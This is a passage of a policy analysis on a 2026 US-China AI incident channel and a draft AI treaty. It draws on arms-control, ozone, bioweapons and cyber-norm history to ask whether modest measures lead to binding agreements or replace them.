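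Ratification is mainly an American problem. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. A president could instead seek simple majorities in both houses of Congress, as Richard Nixon did for a 1972 agreement limiting Soviet and American missiles. Opponents would probably challenge the research ban in court. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided how far the government can go to keep such information secret.

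A deal between two countries would also last only until a third caught up, which Scher and colleagues guess would take a couple of years. Their draft bans AI chip sales to countries that stay outside, which gives them a strong reason to join. The Security Council could oblige every state to take part, as it did with Resolution 1540, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto that.

Taiwan is an awkward case, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to an existing arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

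In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarized by the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible. Governments that had already developed inspection methods could make better use of such a moment.

### Treaties that ended

A legally binding agreement can still end. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, which lasted three decades. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years, leaving in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind of missile.

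The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that such delays are part of a general pattern: Washington is so attached to the arms control process that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case fits this pattern, though leaving the treaty did not bring the Russian missile under control either.

By contrast, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. Its terms allowed only one extension, and President Biden used it in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating seriously about other weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future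 of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the mutual checks before the treaty expired.

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events require it. Withdrawal would matter sooner than it did under the INF Treaty, whose members had destroyed their missiles and would have needed years to build new ones. A country that left an AI treaty would still have its chips and could start a large training run within days. Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy the chips, which might extend the delay to a decade or more, but chose to keep them for the benefits of existing AI.

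Their main safeguard is that the remaining members would stop selling chips to a country that left and could attack its data centers if it resumed banned training. That threat works only if the country believes it, and a nuclear-armed state might not.

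## Do modest measures lead to binding ones or replace them?

Few people expect a binding AI treaty soon, and much of the argument over the incident channel is about whether it makes one more likely later. Supporters expect small steps to lead to larger ones, while critics fear that governments will stop after the first.

### How a small step could help or hinder

The argument that modest measures lead to binding ones relies on contacts, shared terms and a record of kept promises. Officials who meet every few months learn who in the other government can make which decisions. If they agree on what counts as an AI incident, negotiators can copy the definition into a later treaty. Each alert that turns out to be true gives the recipient some reason to believe a bigger promise.

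According to the substitute argument, a channel lets both presidents announce progress on AI, and worried voters may then turn to other matters. Governments have few officials who understand both AI and the rival country, and those who are drafting alert forms can't also work on limits for training runs. Companies that oppose regulation can point to the channel as proof that governments are already dealing with the problem.

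A third possibility is that the small step makes no difference. A political change, such as a frightening crisis or a new leader, may lead to both the small step and the later treaty. The order of events alone can't show which explanation is right.

### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline on 20 June 1963. On 5 August, together with Britain, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably led to both agreements, along with public fear of radioactive fallout in the case of the treaty. The hotline agreement is a weaker explanation for the treaty, because talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and President Kennedy promoted both ideas in the same speech on 10 June. The hotline itself did not open until 30 August, so no message sent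 over it could have helped the negotiators.

The partial test ban treaty may itself have replaced a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all tests, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Once testing moved underground, the fallout mostly stopped and public pressure faded. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force. However, the dispute over inspections was already blocking a complete ban, so the partial one may not have displaced it.

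### From Helsinki to a treaty on conventional forces

In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment that included advance notice of large military exercises in Europe. The Stockholm Document of September 1986, also a political commitment, made the arrangement much stricter.

| Provision | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
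| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Host may invite them | Host must invite them to exercises above 17,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right to refuse |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the European border | Everything west of the Urals |

This is good evidence that modest measures can lead to binding ones, because the negotiators at Stockholm could start from existing duties and tighten them. The inspections also gave armies practice in receiving foreign officers. In August 1987 American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk, four months before the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which required far more intrusive inspections.

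The improvement still took eleven years, and the record over that time was mixed. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise without stating how many troops would take part. The Stockholm talks began in January 1984 and made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In August 1986 he sent the chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil.

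In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe. They negotiated it in 20 months, during which the Berlin Wall fell. Earlier talks on cutting forces in central Europe had lasted from 1973 to 1989 without result, although the Helsinki notices were in effect for most of that time. The small steps probably made the treaty quicker to write once Soviet policy had changed, but there is little sign that they caused that change.

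The failed talks also show how a modest measure can relieve pressure. In the early 1970s Senator Mike Mansfield campaigned to halve the number of American troops in Europe. The Nixon administration replied that the United States should not make cuts unilaterally when it could trade them for concessions in negotiations. Mansfield's campaign failed, and the negotiations produced no cuts.

### The ozone agreements

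The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was legally binding but modest. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and share information about the ozone layer, but the convention did not limit any chemical. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999, and later amendments phased them out.

The delegates at Vienna failed to agree on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals, so they passed a resolution asking for new negotiations, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, supported international limits. Without these developments, governments might have missed the 1987 target. But because of the resolution, a negotiation was already scheduled when the evidence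 and the industry's position changed.

Governments took the same approach to climate change, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions kept rising. A few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop replacements, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers, but is closer to the climate case in how much governments and companies would give up by accepting limits.

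### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and they expanded the list in 1991. In the first three decades, fewer than half of the members reported in any year; around 2011, about 70 of 165 did. Participation has since risen to somewhat more than half. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also find that doubts about the reports' accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of them have limited their value.

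At least one early set of reports was badly misleading. The Soviet Union took part in the reporting from 1987 while secretly running the largest known biological weapons program. Russia partly admitted to the program in its 1992 report.

From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defense and commercial secrets at risk. That December, at a conference of the convention's members, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Afterwards governments met regularly to discuss national laws and laboratory safety, but not verification.

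In December 2022, after about 20 years of standstill, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to study verification and other improvements, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*. Its mandate covers confidence-building and "possible legally binding measures" (UNIDIR (2026)). The members' annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions, according to CBW Events, which reports on the talks, although the group's chair, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft text in July 2025. Meyer blamed the "international situation" for the biggest gap in controls on biological weapons (Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*).

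The yearly reports probably did not replace inspections. The United States rejected the protocol because it objected to the inspections, not because it thought the reports were enough. But fifteen years of reports had not built enough trust to overcome that objection. The milder meetings after 2001 look more like a substitute for inspections, since they gave governments something to do together once verification was off the agenda.

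### Norms for cyberspace

In 2015 a UN expert group's report set out eleven voluntary norms, including one discouraging attacks on critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed them the same year. In 2017 the next group of experts failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks. The UN then set up two rival groups, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. The most practical result was a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents, which the UN opened in 2024.

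Russia has called for a binding treaty, and the United States and its allies have answered that existing law and the voluntary norms are enough for now. This is the clearest case of governments using a modest measure as an argument against a binding one. But they probably would have refused anyway, because they suspect Moscow of wanting a treaty that helps governments control information.

States adopted a binding convention on cybercrime in December 2024. As with Resolution 1540, they found it easier to accept legal duties aimed at criminals than limits on themselves.

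The United States and China reached an agreement against commercial hacking in 2015. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of forecasts from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Elly Rostoum says that if the deal had any force, "that's pretty much gone now".

There is a similar dispute over autonomous weapons. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva extended their talks by two years without committing to binding rules (AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". But the forum decides by consensus, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The governments that wanted a treaty were not satisfied with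 more meetings, and seven of them, including Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations.

Such governments can negotiate outside the forum, as they did in 1997 when they agreed to ban landmines. The United States, Russia and China did not join that ban. An AI agreement without the United States and China would exclude the countries whose companies lead the field.

### Why remembered successes mislead

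Histories of arms control usually begin with a successful treaty and trace the steps that preceded it. This creates a selection problem, because small steps that never led to a treaty are easy to forget.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival states tried 50 modest measures and signed five binding treaties, four of which followed one of those measures. A historian who studied only the treaties would find that 80% began with a modest measure, but would not see that only 8% of the measures were followed by a treaty. To learn whether the measures helped, the historian would need to compare that 8% with how often similar rivals signed treaties without them.

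Modest measures do not always lead to binding limits. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, and in 2005 they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but they have not agreed to limit their arsenals. States have also agreed to binding limits without a comparable series of small steps beforehand, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers negotiated in about three months.

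The argument that modest measures replace binding ones has a selection problem too. Governments often choose a modest measure because they have already failed to agree on anything stronger. Progress toward a binding agreement will therefore often stall after a modest measure even if the measure does no harm, just as deaths are common in hospitals because sick people go there.

### The argument over AI in 2026

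Before the September summit, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard argued in *Guardrails for the machine age* that the Geneva talks and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had laid a foundation for a binding accord. It called for the accord to cover AI systems that improve themselves and to require outside audits before release. The summit produced a dialogue and a plan for a channel rather than a binding accord. But too little time had passed to refute the argument that modest measures lead to binding ones, especially as the change of American president had interrupted the earlier talks.

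Chris McGuire doubts that the U.S.-China relationship can produce much more than the September result. He told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation (VOA). If he is right, more meetings won't achieve much until something changes the competition, as Gorbachev changed the talks in Europe. McGuire still sees value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Melanie Sisson is more hopeful that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

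The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments need mutual self-interest, not trust. A runaway AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing has selfish reasons to want American safeguards. Kevin Allison, another contributor to the collection by Lewis and colleagues, also started from Beijing's interest in protecting the Party, but he expected "at best" a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, because the two sides define risk differently. The disagreement depends partly on which danger is being discussed. Washington has no reason to help suppress criticism of the Party, but both governments would want to stop an agent that was shutting down power stations.

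The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the autumn:

- an "AI red phone"
- a definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public
- a joint statement by the presidents

The summit produced agreement on the first and part of the third, but no known agreement on the others.

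Specialists also disagree about how much effort small steps take. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was "the low-hanging fruit". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that nothing with the Chinese government is low-hanging fruit, not even the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. If Sullivan is right, the worry about scarce diplomatic attention deserves more weight.

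Other critics think the approach is too slow or too weak. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that testing models before release and controlling exports "fall far short", and that only an international ban would be enough. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for a slower pace, but wanted "practical solutions" to match the urgency (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying "it can't wait until 2027" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The ozone path took two and a half years, which would be too slow for her timetable.

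Neither government was offering a pause, so the channel could not have displaced one. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China has also rejected calls to slow down, according to a Carnegie Endowment scholar in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

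The channel could still weaken pressure for laws at home, though the evidence so far is mixed. Trump called his November trip a resounding success although it produced few tangible results (KJZZ), which fits the fear that leaders will claim credit for very little. But Ansari made her demand two months after the channel was announced, so it had not quieted every critic. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November, which may give supporters of regulation more influence in 2027.

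### How to tell a first step from a substitute

The earlier cases suggest five things to watch for.

| Sign | Suggests a first step | Suggests a substitute | Public record, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written triggers | Both governments use the same list of events | Each decides case by case what to report | No list |
| Named staff | A permanent office with technical experts and a budget | Contact depends on whoever is negotiating about trade | No office announced |
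| Exercises | Regular drills that lead to changes in procedure | One test message for the cameras | No test announced |
| Widening scope | Lower thresholds, more detail or new subjects | The same wording at every summit | Human control of conventional forces claimed by Washington, not confirmed by Beijing |
| New domestic law | Developers must report incidents to their government by a deadline | Officials cite the channel as a reason not to legislate | No specific federal reporting duty |

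Written triggers are a weak sign on their own, because many members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not fill in the detailed forms they had. Someone has to read the reports and be able to ask questions about them, which is one reason to look for permanent staff. Exercises are also easy to stage, but they count for more when they expose a problem and the two sides fix it.

Changes in scope are more informative when they are specific. The difference between Helsinki and Stockholm can be measured in troop numbers and days of notice. An AI equivalent might be a shorter deadline for alerts or a duty to report near misses. Specific dates are informative too. The Vienna delegates set a target date for the next agreement and met it. The United States and China set November 2026 for their next exchange on AI, and neither has confirmed that it took place.

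New domestic law is the most convincing of the five, because a government has to overcome opposition from its own companies to pass it, and the rival can read the text. State laws count for less than federal ones but can still help. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. An audit could uncover an incident that a company had missed, though the federal government would still need a way to learn of it.

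Governments may keep triggers and drills secret, so officials may be acting even when there is no public evidence of it. A new law, or a new office that needs money from Congress, is harder to hide.
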